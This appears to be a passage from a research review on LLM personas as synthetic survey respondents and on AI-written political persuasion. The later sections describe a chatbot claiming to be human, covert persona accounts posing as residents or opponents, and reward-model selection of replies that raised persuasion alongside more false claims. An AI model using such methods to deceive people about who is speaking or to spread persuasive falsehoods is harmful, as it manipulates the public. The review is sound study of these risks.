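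The prompt may explain some of the other errors. It gave GPT-5.4 rough rates of "don't know" answers and listed District of Columbia statehood, budget trade-offs, third parties and deportation as subjects on which many people have no opinion. Questions on those four subjects had the next-largest errors, from 8.8 to 11.0 points. The researchers may have added the guidance because such questions are hard, but if it overstated people's uncertainty, it would have made the estimates worse.

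Asking GPT-5.4 to reason through the persona's traits before answering cut the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Combining GPT and Claude models made no difference, which suggests that they share the same biases. Adding current news to the prompts made most answers worse. The news summary included estimates of national opinion, and the personas all moved towards those estimates, losing much of their variety.

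*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from two openly available models with those of US participants in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Persona prompts did not clearly improve accuracy overall and often reduced it. Accuracy changed little on most questions, and much of the loss came from a few questions and some underrepresented groups. One possible reason is that a model can do well by giving the most common answer for everyone. If 70 per cent of people trust their neighbours, a model that always answers "yes" is right 70 per cent of the time, and a persona prompt that makes it rely on a stereotype can only lower that score unless the stereotype is accurate.

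*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large US election survey and found wide differences between models and weaker results for uncommon groups. Listing the same facts about each persona in a different order moved some topline results by ten points or more. A person's opinions don't depend on whether a form asks for age before religion, so shifts of this size are errors. A researcher could also try several orders and keep the one that gives the most convenient result.

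### Why more personas do not help

A human poll becomes more precise as more people take part, and it is tempting to expect the same of a silicon sample, since another thousand personas cost little. But larger samples reduce only the error that comes from chance. They don't reduce bias, which is the error that would remain after asking an unlimited number of personas. The two combine as

total error = √(bias² + sampling variance).

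On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, the sampling variance for a random sample of *n* people is 2,500/*n*, measured in squared percentage points. If the personas' bias is 6.7 points, a sample of 500 personas has a variance of 5 and a total error of √(44.9 + 5), or about 7.1 points. Increasing the sample to 5,000 lowers the variance to 0.5 and the total error to about 6.7 points, a reduction of less than half a point. For an unbiased sample of real people, the same increase would cut the error from 2.2 points to 0.7.

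Morris and colleagues found an even smaller improvement than in the example when they ran THESEUS with different numbers of personas. The mean absolute error was 6.8 points with 500 personas and 6.7 with 5,000, and the error for party groups stayed at around 11 points. The improvement was probably smaller because each persona gave probabilities, which vary less between personas than yes-or-no answers do.

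By the same formula, a bias of 6.7 points is as damaging as the chance error in a perfectly random sample of 56 people. Real polls are not perfectly random, and larger samples don't reduce their biases either. People now also use AI to fake answers to human surveys. But a margin of error calculated from 5,000 personas would be about 1.4 points, though the typical error is several times larger. The risk is greatest when a company publishes such figures as a poll.

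Morris and colleagues attributed 3.0 points of the error to the language model, after subtracting the 3.6 points by which their imputed traits differed on average from the real distributions. That subtraction probably understates the model's share. If the two sources of error were independent, their squares would add, as in the formula above, and the model's share would be about 5.5 points.

### The 2026 Senate elections

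Tests on past surveys can overstate a model's accuracy because the survey results may be in its training data. Trump's approval rating, for example, appears in thousands of news stories. Testing a model on an election that has not yet happened rules this out, and the election result doesn't depend on the accuracy of any pollster's interviews.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026) compares synthetic polls with real surveys in 14 competitive states. The company drew 1,000 personas per state from a table of 21 million combinations of traits and places, adjusted to match the 2024 election and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. GPT-6 Sol estimated each persona's probability of voting for each candidate. The company finalized its forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

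The measure here was the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss. It penalises large misses more than the mean absolute error does. If one forecaster misses by 4 points in each of four states and another misses by 1, 1, 1 and 13 points, both have a mean absolute error of 4 points, but their root-mean-square errors are 4.0 and 6.6 points.

On this measure, the synthetic forecasts missed the margin between the two main candidates by 8.3 points, and the polling averages missed it by 6.4. The synthetic forecasts got 9 of the 14 winners right, and the polls got 10. Moving one point of the vote from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two points, so an 8.3-point error in the margin is an error of about 4 points in each candidate's share. That is smaller than THESEUS's average error of 6.6 points over its 16 questions, as expected if voting follows party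 more closely than most opinions do.

Both kinds of forecast overestimated how well Republicans would do, the synthetic ones by an average of 5.7 points and the polls by 3.8. The mean squared error is the square of this average lean plus the variance of the errors across states, so the two can be separated. Without the lean, the errors would have been about 6 points for the synthetic forecasts and 5 for the polls. Most of the polls' advantage therefore came from their smaller lean towards Republicans rather than from more accurate predictions of how the states differed.

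Late changes in opinion may explain part of the lean that the two methods shared. The rest of the synthetic forecasts' lean might come from adjusting the personas to the 2024 election, when voters were more favourable to Republicans, though the test does not isolate this effect. With only 14 races, a few surprising results could change the comparison considerably, and the returns were still preliminary when Verasight calculated the errors. Even so, the test does not support the idea that a current model can replace state polls, and the synthetic forecasts already drew on election results and human survey data.

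### Are differences between groups too large or too small?

Verasight also compared its personas' votes with the CNN Voter Poll, a survey of real people. The personas generally got the direction of the differences right but made them too small. The correlation between the synthetic and human estimates was 0.79. The personas did worst on young voters, independents who leaned towards neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024.

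In the Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Smith and colleagues compared answers from digital twins with high-quality opinion polls. The twins gave a poor picture of the public as a whole and an especially poor one of some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. According to the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, the twins also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look "nearly universal".

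The form of the answer may explain why synthetic respondents can either exaggerate or understate differences between groups. Suppose that 60 per cent of rural adults and 40 per cent of urban adults oppose a rule, and that a model has learned these figures exactly. If it gives the more likely answer for every persona, all the rural personas and none of the urban ones will oppose the rule, so a real difference of 20 points becomes 100. If the model instead gives probabilities that are slightly too close to 50 per cent, such as 55 per cent opposition for rural personas and 45 per cent for urban ones, the difference shrinks to 10 points.

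Verasight's recent tests used probabilities, but in its first test GPT-4o-mini predicted an answer for each persona, and its answers to the zoning question exaggerated support on both sides. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' results, the post-trained models that roughly doubled the differences between groups were also writing individual answers. If Pew's twins each chose a single option, that alone could account for much of the disagreement.

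The source of the personas' traits could also matter. A twin of a real person takes its party, ideology and voting record from that same person. THESEUS used separate statistical models to impute these traits, so it could more easily produce a Republican with a Democrat's voting record. Suppose that 90 per cent of real Republicans and 10 per cent of real Democrats support a policy, and that one persona in five has a party label that doesn't fit the rest of its profile. If the model answers according to the rest of the profile, support falls to 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74 per cent among "Republicans" and rises to 26 per cent among "Democrats", which narrows the gap from 80 points to 48.

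This would fit the THESEUS results by party, where the estimates for both Republicans and Democrats were too close to an even split. The error was 11.7 points for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats, about twice the topline error, and these errors partly cancelled in the national figures. Morris and colleagues did not find the same bias towards an even split among Black voters, young people or graduates, whose traits came directly from the census. So a single silicon sample can understate the differences between parties without understating those between other groups.

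The tests also differed in subject, since Verasight's election test covered a choice between candidates and Pew's covered public opinion more broadly. A model may link identity to a social issue more rigidly than to a vote. These results don't establish how much each difference in design contributed. Running the same personas on the same questions twice, once for single answers and once for probabilities, would test the first explanation directly. Until then, it would be unwise to correct a silicon sample by increasing or reducing its group differences by a standard amount.

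### Twins built from long interviews

The strongest evidence for simulated respondents comes from a study that collected far more information about each person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They used each transcript as the prompt for that person's digital twin. The participants and their twins answered the same questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes.

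The interview-based twins matched about 69 per cent of the participants' answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81 per cent of their own earlier answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the twins a score of 85 per cent. Personas with only demographic details scored about 71 per cent on the same scale and had larger gaps in accuracy between political groups. When the researchers removed four-fifths of each transcript at random, the twins' score fell only to about 79 per cent, so a much shorter interview might be nearly as useful.

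Other digital twins have done much worse. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) covers 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as people's attitudes to hiring algorithms and their willingness to share misinformation. Each twin was given a real person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The twins' answers were only slightly more accurate than those of a model without personal information, and their average correlation with the real person's answers was 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper describes five distortions: the twins relied on stereotypes, differed too little from one another, represented some kinds of people better than others, had an ideological slant, and behaved more rationally than people do.

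The two results conflict less than they seem to. If 80 per cent of people support a policy, twins that all answer "support" match 80 per cent of people's answers but contain no information about who disagrees. A score based on matching answers can therefore be high when a correlation is low. The tasks also differed. A two-hour conversation about someone's life and politics is likely to touch on the subjects of a general social survey, but may contain little that predicts their reaction to an unfamiliar experiment.

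With Park and colleagues' method, a researcher still has to find and interview people, but can question the participants' twins again later without contacting anyone. That could be valuable for a panel of people who are hard to reach, if the researcher regularly checks the twins against new answers from the participants.

### Trying out questions before asking people

Errors in simulated responses matter less when a survey of real people will follow, because researchers can use it to find them. A researcher can give a draft questionnaire to a few hundred personas to look for missing answer options or to see which topics seem likely to divide people. Campaigns use simulated audiences in a similar way to compare draft messages.

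A trial of this kind can still miss problems. Real people misread questions, lose patience and admit that they have no opinion. The personas in Verasight's first test almost never said "don't know" about zoning, so their answers would not have revealed that many people might not understand the question. Talking to a few real respondents would be a better way to check the wording.

Companies that sell simulated respondents make a stronger case for them. CMOtech UK, a marketing news site, reported on a study of simulated audiences from one such company, Electric Twin. Michael Muthukrishna, a professor of economic psychology who worked on the study, said that the answers fell within the same range as real people's on most of the questions. The study presents synthetic audiences as a tool for early exploration before larger studies with people. Good results on most questions are consistent with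 Verasight's findings, since THESEUS also did well on some questions and missed others by more than ten points. A customer asking a new question has no human answers to compare against, and so cannot tell whether the simulated answers are accurate.

*Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) proposes three inexpensive checks for this situation. The first tests whether the answers are logically possible. If rural personas rate the gas appliance rule at 3 out of 7 on average and urban ones at 5, an "average" resident cannot be at 5.5, because any mixture of the two groups must average between 3 and 5. The second repeats the prompts after minor updates to the model, which would have exposed the kind of change that Bisbee and colleagues found. The third compares the differences between groups with what people who know the subject expect.

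These checks can identify a bad simulation, but a model could pass all three and still overstate support for the rule by ten points in every group. Comparing the results with experts' expectations also favours simulations that repeat accepted ideas, so it could lead researchers to reject an accurate but surprising answer. The proposal is more convincing when asking people would be harmful or impossible, such as in research on disturbing content or a company's trade secrets.

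Researchers are also trying to simulate how people arrive at an answer. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) applied personas inspired by CASM to the 2026 midterm elections. CASM is a field that studies how survey respondents understand a question, recall relevant information, form a judgement and choose an answer. Morris and colleagues suggest adding a separate step that predicts whether a person has an opinion at all. For the woman outside town, the model would first have to estimate whether she had heard of the appliance rule, and only then whether she was against it.

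## Randomised experiments on persuasive messages

A persona that represents its group badly may still persuade people. Psychologists have two reasons to expect a political identity to make a message more persuasive. People tend to listen more to those who seem similar to themselves, so a reader who heats with propane might give the propane paragraph more weight than the same argument from a city lawyer. Arguments may also be more persuasive when they are framed around values the audience already holds, a technique researchers call moral reframing. A campaigner who wants conservatives to accept the gas appliance rule might present it as a way to protect the land their grandchildren will inherit.

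Similarity between author and reader can only help if the reader forms some impression of the author, but a reframed argument could work on a reader who never thinks about who wrote it.

### The partisan role-play experiment

Hackenburg and colleagues tested both ideas in their late 2023 experiment on partisan role-play, with 2,501 Republicans and 2,454 Democrats. The messages concerned vaccine mandates, the deportation of illegal immigrants and the claim that US elections are rigged. Some participants read three messages in favour of these propositions, and others read three against them. GPT-4 argued both sides in the role of each party, so it sometimes defended deportations in the language of a Democrat. A message counted as matched if it used the language of the reader's own party, and as mismatched otherwise.

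Participants rated their support for each proposition from 0 to 100. A message against a proposition succeeds by lowering that number. The paper's main results compare the groups' average support without adjusting for this, so a negative difference in the rows for these messages means the role-playing model did better. For example, if support for vaccine mandates averages 40 after a matched message against them and 44 after a mismatched one, the difference is −4, and the matched message did better.

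Across the three issues, matched messages were not clearly more persuasive than mismatched ones. The difference was 1.7 points for messages in favour and −0.6 points for messages against. Both differences favour matching, but chance could easily produce differences of this size. Matched role-play was also not clearly more persuasive than GPT-4 without a role. It had a small advantage for messages in favour (1.2 points) and a small disadvantage for messages against (1.3 points). Different people read the two sets of messages, so it is reasonable to average these results, and the average is close to zero. Judging from the published P values, the margin of error on that average is about 1.5 points either way, so a large general benefit from role-play is unlikely.

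These averages mix left-wing and right-wing positions, because being "in favour" is the right-wing side on deportations and rigged elections but the left-wing side on vaccine mandates. The results for the six separate positions are more informative. With signs reversed where necessary, so that a positive number always favours the messages named first, the differences in points were:

| Position argued | Matched role vs mismatched role | Matched role vs no role | Matched role vs consultants | No role vs consultants |
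|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections are rigged (right) | **+4.3** | +2.6 | **+6.7** | **+4.1** |
| For deportations (right) | +1.2 | +1.5 | **+4.9** | +3.4 |
| Against vaccine mandates (right) | **+3.7** | −0.3 | **+5.9** | **+6.3** |
| Elections are not rigged (left) | −0.6 | −2.4 | −1.6 | +0.9 |
| Against deportations (left) | −1.4 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| For vaccine mandates (left) | −0.3 | −0.3 | +1.2 | +1.5 |

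Figures in bold remain statistically significant after a correction for testing six positions at once.

Matching made a clear difference for two of the three right-wing positions and for none of the left-wing ones. But matched messages against vaccine mandates did no better than messages without a role, and mismatched ones did worse, so using the wrong party's language seems to have made those messages less persuasive.

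Matched role-play may have improved on GPT-4 without a role only on the issue of rigged elections, and that 2.6-point difference is not significant after the correction. In a supplementary analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found a clearer gain of 3.7 points among Democrats. Since the two parties had nearly equal numbers, this implies a gain of only about 1.4 points among Republicans. A Democratic voice telling Democrats that elections are rigged is close to a pure case of moral reframing, because it puts an unwelcome claim in familiar terms. The gain among Democrats is the only one of this kind that the researchers report, so it should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

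### Comparisons with human writers

Eight professional consultants wrote 18 messages, three for each position. GPT-4 in a matched role beat them by about 5 to 7 points on the right-wing positions and did about as well on the left-wing ones. Without a role, GPT-4 still beat the consultants by an average of 3.0 points on messages in favour and 2.4 points on messages against, so the role was not the main reason for its advantage.

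All eight consultants were Democrats, because the researchers had trouble recruiting conservatives. They may have been bad at arguing for right-wing positions, such as the claim that elections are rigged. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the consultants had put less effort into the right-wing messages and found that these were about as long as the left-wing ones (184 words compared with 188). But the consultants had to stay under 200 words and came close to the limit for both, so length is weak evidence of effort. Consultants may also be more used to writing slogans and speeches than short arguments, and they often work in teams for weeks. The tie on left-wing positions is more convincing, because there the consultants were arguing for their own side, but it is based on only nine of their messages.

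Experiments with GPT-3 and related models found that their messages persuaded people about as well as messages written by humans. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports that a 2024 experiment by Goldstein and others found that propaganda from a model based on GPT-3 could persuade people as well as human propaganda. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 4,829 Americans from late 2022. Messages from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 raised support by 3.6 points for a public smoking ban, by 1.8 points for an assault weapons ban, and by an average of 3.2 points for four other policies, including a carbon tax. Members of the public also wrote messages about smoking and guns, with a $100 prize for the most persuasive message on smoking. Their messages raised support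 by 3.4 points for the smoking ban and 2.4 points for the weapons ban, about as much as the models' messages did.

The human messages were more personal, using "I" or a similar word about once in every 150 words, while the models' messages used almost none. Readers also saw less storytelling and more logic in the models' messages. Bai and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of writing may persuade people in partly different ways, although their analysis cannot establish this. An impersonal argument can persuade as well as a personal one, so it is a strong alternative to persona text.

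Newer models have been more persuasive than professional campaign material, at least in conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between chatbots and real campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested newer models on 19,145 participants, found that the chatbots were more persuasive. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for a campaign video. They raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 14 points, compared with 6 for campaign material, although the 6-point figure came from an earlier experiment and the researchers had to adjust it for differences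 between the samples.

The comparison in that study was also uneven, because the videos lasted a minute or less, while a typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. The result therefore shows how well a current model can argue when someone keeps talking to it. It provides little evidence about what a persona would add, because the prompts asked for persuasion or for facts.

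### Why the role made so little difference

Hackenburg and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effect of role-play. GPT-4 may have misjudged what partisans believe, or post-training may have reduced each party to its most common opinion, so that the model played an off-putting stereotype. As evidence for the first explanation, they point out that when the model role-played a partisan, readers identified its party only 46 per cent of the time.

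That figure is informative only when compared with what readers thought when GPT-4 had no role. According to the supplement, 51 per cent of readers took the author for a Democrat when GPT-4 wrote as one, compared with 45 per cent when it had no role. For Republicans, the figures were 42 and 35 per cent. Assigning GPT-4 a party therefore changed who readers thought the author was in only about 6 cases in 100. The position argued was probably a stronger clue, since readers would take someone defending deportations for a Republican in almost any wording, and the researchers had told GPT-4 not to reveal its party.

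The experiment was therefore a weak test of similarity. Suppose that taking the author for a fellow partisan makes a message 10 points more persuasive, which would be a very large effect. If role-play gives 6 more readers in 100 that impression, the average gain is

0.06 × 10 = 0.6 points,

which is well within the margin of error. Similarity did increase persuasion in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), but there both the persuader and the audience were model personas, so the result may only reflect what the model had learned about the theory. The null result is better evidence against a large benefit from moral reframing, which does not depend on readers noticing who is speaking.

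If matched messages had put readers off with stereotypes, they should have been less persuasive than messages without a role. The two were equally persuasive on average, so stereotyping can explain the result only if some benefit happened to cancel the harm. Readers also suspected AI less often when GPT-4 wrote as a Democrat (19 per cent) than when it had no role (27 per cent), which would be unlikely if the messages were obvious caricatures. The messages dealt with specific propositions, and Cheng and colleagues found less caricature on specific topics than on broad ones.

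It is more plausible that GPT-4 appealed to the wrong values. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested climate messages in three experiments with 3,455 people. Most conservatives and most liberals shared the same top moral value, care and compassion, whereas earlier research had often appealed to values that conservatives supposedly hold, such as purity. Messages that matched a reader's own top value modestly increased outcomes such as concern about climate change and support for climate policy. Messages based on a wrong guess about that value backfired among moderates and conservatives. A model told only that its reader is a Republican may well guess a stereotypical value such as purity.

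Moral reframing also did poorly in a much larger set of experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Models told to use moral reframing were less persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The best of the eight strategies was to provide facts and evidence, which added 2.3 points. Chen and colleagues later found that the same instruction made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, so the best strategy evidently depends on the model. Neither study suggests that a model should begin with the audience's moral identity.

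### Tailoring a message to its reader

Writing in the voice of the reader's party is a crude form of tailoring, which means adapting a message to what the writer knows about the reader. A model can also use details such as the reader's age, job, beliefs and reasons for holding an opinion.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with about 1,800 people in each, one on immigration and the other on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's existing view. Some people read one message, either generic or tailored to their traits and beliefs, and others had a six-turn conversation. Attitudes generally moved by 2.5 to 4 points, and tailored messages did no better than generic ones. The study could reliably detect differences of roughly 2 points or more.

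Argyle and colleagues also compared one-sentence summaries of the messages and found that the tailored and generic versions made largely the same arguments. This makes the results easier to interpret, because any difference must come from how the messages presented those arguments. But it may also have limited how much tailoring could help. A writer who knew that a reader's house lost power four times last winter would probably choose a different argument, as well as different words.

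In the British experiments, which were large enough to detect a smaller effect, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added 0.43 points on average to an effect of about 8.5 points. They tried putting a person's initial opinion and reasons in the prompt, and training models on such information together with demographic details. No method added more than a point. A gain this small is compatible with Argyle and colleagues' null result. It could still matter to a campaign that sends millions of messages, but training models specifically to persuade had larger effects.

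Studies have found mixed results on whether tailoring messages to their readers makes them more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to readers' psychological profiles were more influential than generic ones, across seven sub-studies with 1,788 people in total. Simchon and others found small gains from matching political advertisements to personality, according to *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025). But *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts in which tailored messages were no more persuasive than broad ones.

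Studies of persuasion can also disagree because they measure different things. Chen and colleagues warn that how persuasive people think a message is rarely correlates with how much it changes minds. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), for example, participants most often rated the model's replies as persuasive when those replies used personal stories, but they changed position most often after the model encouraged them to think about real organisations or sources. The models did not use these strategies at random, so the comparison cannot show which one works better. The mismatch does show why a campaign that chooses its persona text by asking people which version they find convincing could choose a less effective one.

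### First-person stories and claimed identities

Partisan role-play uses a party's vocabulary but leaves out much of what makes the propane paragraph distinctive, such as the winter, the stove and the particular woman. An experiment on climate messages comes closer. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave American parents a description of two possible climates in 2050, one after limited action and one after ambitious policies. One group read a factual report, another read an AI-written letter in the voice of a person living in 2050, and a third read one in the voice of their own child, using the child's name, age and location.

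The letters increased empathy for future generations, but neither kind had a detectable effect on support for a package of climate policies. Parents could also donate a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. Those who read a letter were 3 or 4 percentage points more likely to do so, a difference that could be due to chance. A letter from the reader's own child did no better than a letter from a stranger. Both kinds of letter also made the desirable future seem less likely, which may have weakened their effect.

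The null result has two limits. The stories did no better than a report, but every group received climate information, so the stories may still have done better than nothing. The main analysis also included only 1,654 of the 2,422 parents who passed the quality checks. These were the parents who opened both scenarios, including 659 from the report group but only 480 from the group with letters from their own child. If parents who disliked the letters were more likely to stop reading, the groups were no longer comparable, and the letters could look better than they were.

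Climate messages written in other ways have also had modest effects. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested ten well-known strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 points, and none increased donations. The effects varied little between parties, which is further reason to doubt that a message has to sound as if it comes from someone on the reader's own political side.

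Chen and colleagues tested a simpler claim about identity, whether the speaker is human at all. In their first experiment, 5,198 people either talked with a chatbot about college tuition for illegal immigrants or watched a three-minute video. The chatbot told some people it was human and others that it was an AI. This made no difference to how much it persuaded them, with a margin of error equivalent to about 1.6 points on a 0 to 100 scale. In the video, a teacher described undocumented students who had done well at school but could not afford college. It moved attitudes about as much as the chatbot did, by roughly 9 points. The chatbot's instructions included advice on building rapport, so the experiment did not compare a story with facts alone.

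In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with GPT-4.1. The chatbot presented itself as a member of their own party or of the other one, and it either agreed or disagreed with them. Compared with people who talked to an agreeing chatbot from their own party, those who talked to an agreeing chatbot from the other party felt 4.3 points warmer towards that party, and those who talked to a disagreeing chatbot from their own party felt 2.3 points cooler towards their own party.

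Participants' own positions on the issue did not measurably change in any condition. If similarity made arguments more persuasive, a disagreeing ally should have changed people's positions more than a disagreeing opponent. This was a demanding test, because participants had picked issues they cared about, and a chatbot that calls itself a Republican may not count as a fellow Republican as a neighbour would. Still, the experiment suggests that a claimed identity can change how people feel about a group without making its arguments more convincing. A fake account could exploit this by posing as an opponent and behaving badly, even if it persuaded no one on the issue itself.

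Identity can matter more when it gives people a reason for distrust. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economics with ChatGPT. In the control group, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who had first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it fell by 0.86 points, 28 per cent less. A warning about bias in no particular direction reduced persuasion less than the strong partisan warning did, so the partisan element mattered. People who received the strong warning also wrote more and argued more.

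No group in that experiment was told that ChatGPT favoured their own party, so the result does not show that a friendly identity would help. But it fits the results for the vaccine mandate messages, which became less persuasive when they used the opposing party's language but no more persuasive when they used the reader's own party's. A persona may therefore help a covert campaign partly by keeping readers from asking who is behind the message. Comparing it with a plain message whose author is also unknown would not reveal that advantage.

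### Limits of survey experiments

Researchers pay participants to read the messages, and often exclude people who fail attention checks. People browsing a forum can easily ignore a post, and Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that their effects might be smaller in such conditions. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish between getting people to receive a message and getting them to accept it. Including the cost of reaching people, they estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, although ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand. A persona might get more people to read a message even if it doesn't make the message more convincing, because people may stop to read a neighbour's story when they would scroll past an argument. Experiments that show the text to every participant cannot detect this benefit.

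Most of the experiments also expose people to only one message per issue or one conversation, so they don't measure the effect of seeing many similar messages. A reader who sees forty apparently independent residents complain about the gas appliance rule may conclude that the whole town opposes it. Repetition could also make the messages less persuasive if readers notice that the residents all sound alike.

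Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effects of partisan role-play immediately after each message, so it is unclear how long they last. The evidence on duration comes from experiments with conversations. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, about 57 per cent of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. In the British experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Almost none of the changes in feeling that Kim and colleagues found lasted that long. Conversations may also be more persuasive than single messages. In Britain, GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, but Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage for their shorter conversations.

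Participants also know they are in a study. Some may give the answer they think the researchers want, although Bai and colleagues cite evidence that this is uncommon in online survey experiments. For persona text, a larger problem is that a survey gives people little reason to believe the speaker is real. The message has no account history, photograph or mutual friends, and readers may not care who wrote it. In the role-play experiment, a quarter of those who read only the consultants' messages thought an AI had written them. The woman with the propane stove would probably seem more real on her own town's forum, but researchers can recreate that setting only by hiding the experiment from participants, as one team did on Reddit.

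## Training and selecting text for persuasive strength

In most of these experiments, people read the model's first draft. A campaign can try to make the text more persuasive by instructing the model to argue in a particular way, switching to a larger model, or training a model further on texts that have already changed people's minds. It can also have the model write ten versions of the same paragraph and publish the one that seems most likely to persuade. Choosing a version requires a way to score them, such as a reward model or an audience of synthetic respondents.

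### Four ways to strengthen an argument

Hackenburg and colleagues tested these methods in their British experiments on conversation, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. The published paper reports 42,357 participants. The preprint's figure of 76,977 counts responses, since one person could have several conversations.

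Participants rated their agreement with a statement about a British political issue from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models, and rated the statement again. Chance decided which model they met and which of eight strategies it followed. Participants could stop after two turns and still receive their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The main results were:

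| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in pre-training | +1.6 | Mixed |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Training on persuasive examples (open models) | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 |
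| Reward model choosing replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Reward model choosing replies (commercial models) | +0.6 | Not given |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training. Among commercial models, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), although both are probably much larger. It also moved opinion by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version. That gain, from a change in post-training that outsiders cannot inspect, is larger than the 3.2 points the researchers' trend line predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation.

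Training open models to imitate the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment barely made them more persuasive. A likely reason is that whether people change their minds depends partly on who they are. A model that copies a successful conversation also copies many sentences that had no effect.

The reward model worked better. The researchers trained it on earlier conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move, then used it to pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, similar to the older GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so someone with modest resources and suitable data could get around the safeguards that developers build into their largest models.

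Using a reward model to select replies helped commercial models much less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models produce more consistent replies, which gives the reward model less variety to choose from. This fits Grief-Albert and colleagues' finding that post-training makes a model's answers more alike.

### More claims, and more false ones

The methods that increased persuasion usually also increased the number of factual claims in the conversation. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The researchers estimate that the density of claims explains 44 per cent of the differences in persuasion across all experimental conditions, and 75 per cent among models post-trained by their developers.

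The researchers used GPT-4o to count the claims and a version with web search to check 466,769 of them. On a sample of messages, the automatic accuracy ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop, and in one of the experiments it was less accurate than GPT-3.5, a model more than two years older.

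To estimate the methods' combined effect, the researchers selected the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained an average of 22.1 claims, 29.7 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16.0 per cent of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

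False claims do not seem to have made the text more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also had no additional persuasive effect once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. A model that has to supply many facts probably runs out of true ones that help its case and starts adding others. A campaign that selects the most persuasive drafts could therefore spread falsehoods without asking for them.

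### Dialogues with voters

People's opinions of candidates moved less than their opinions on issues. Hause Lin and colleagues studied opinions of candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*. For the US experiment, they recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, and each exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of that effect remained a month later.

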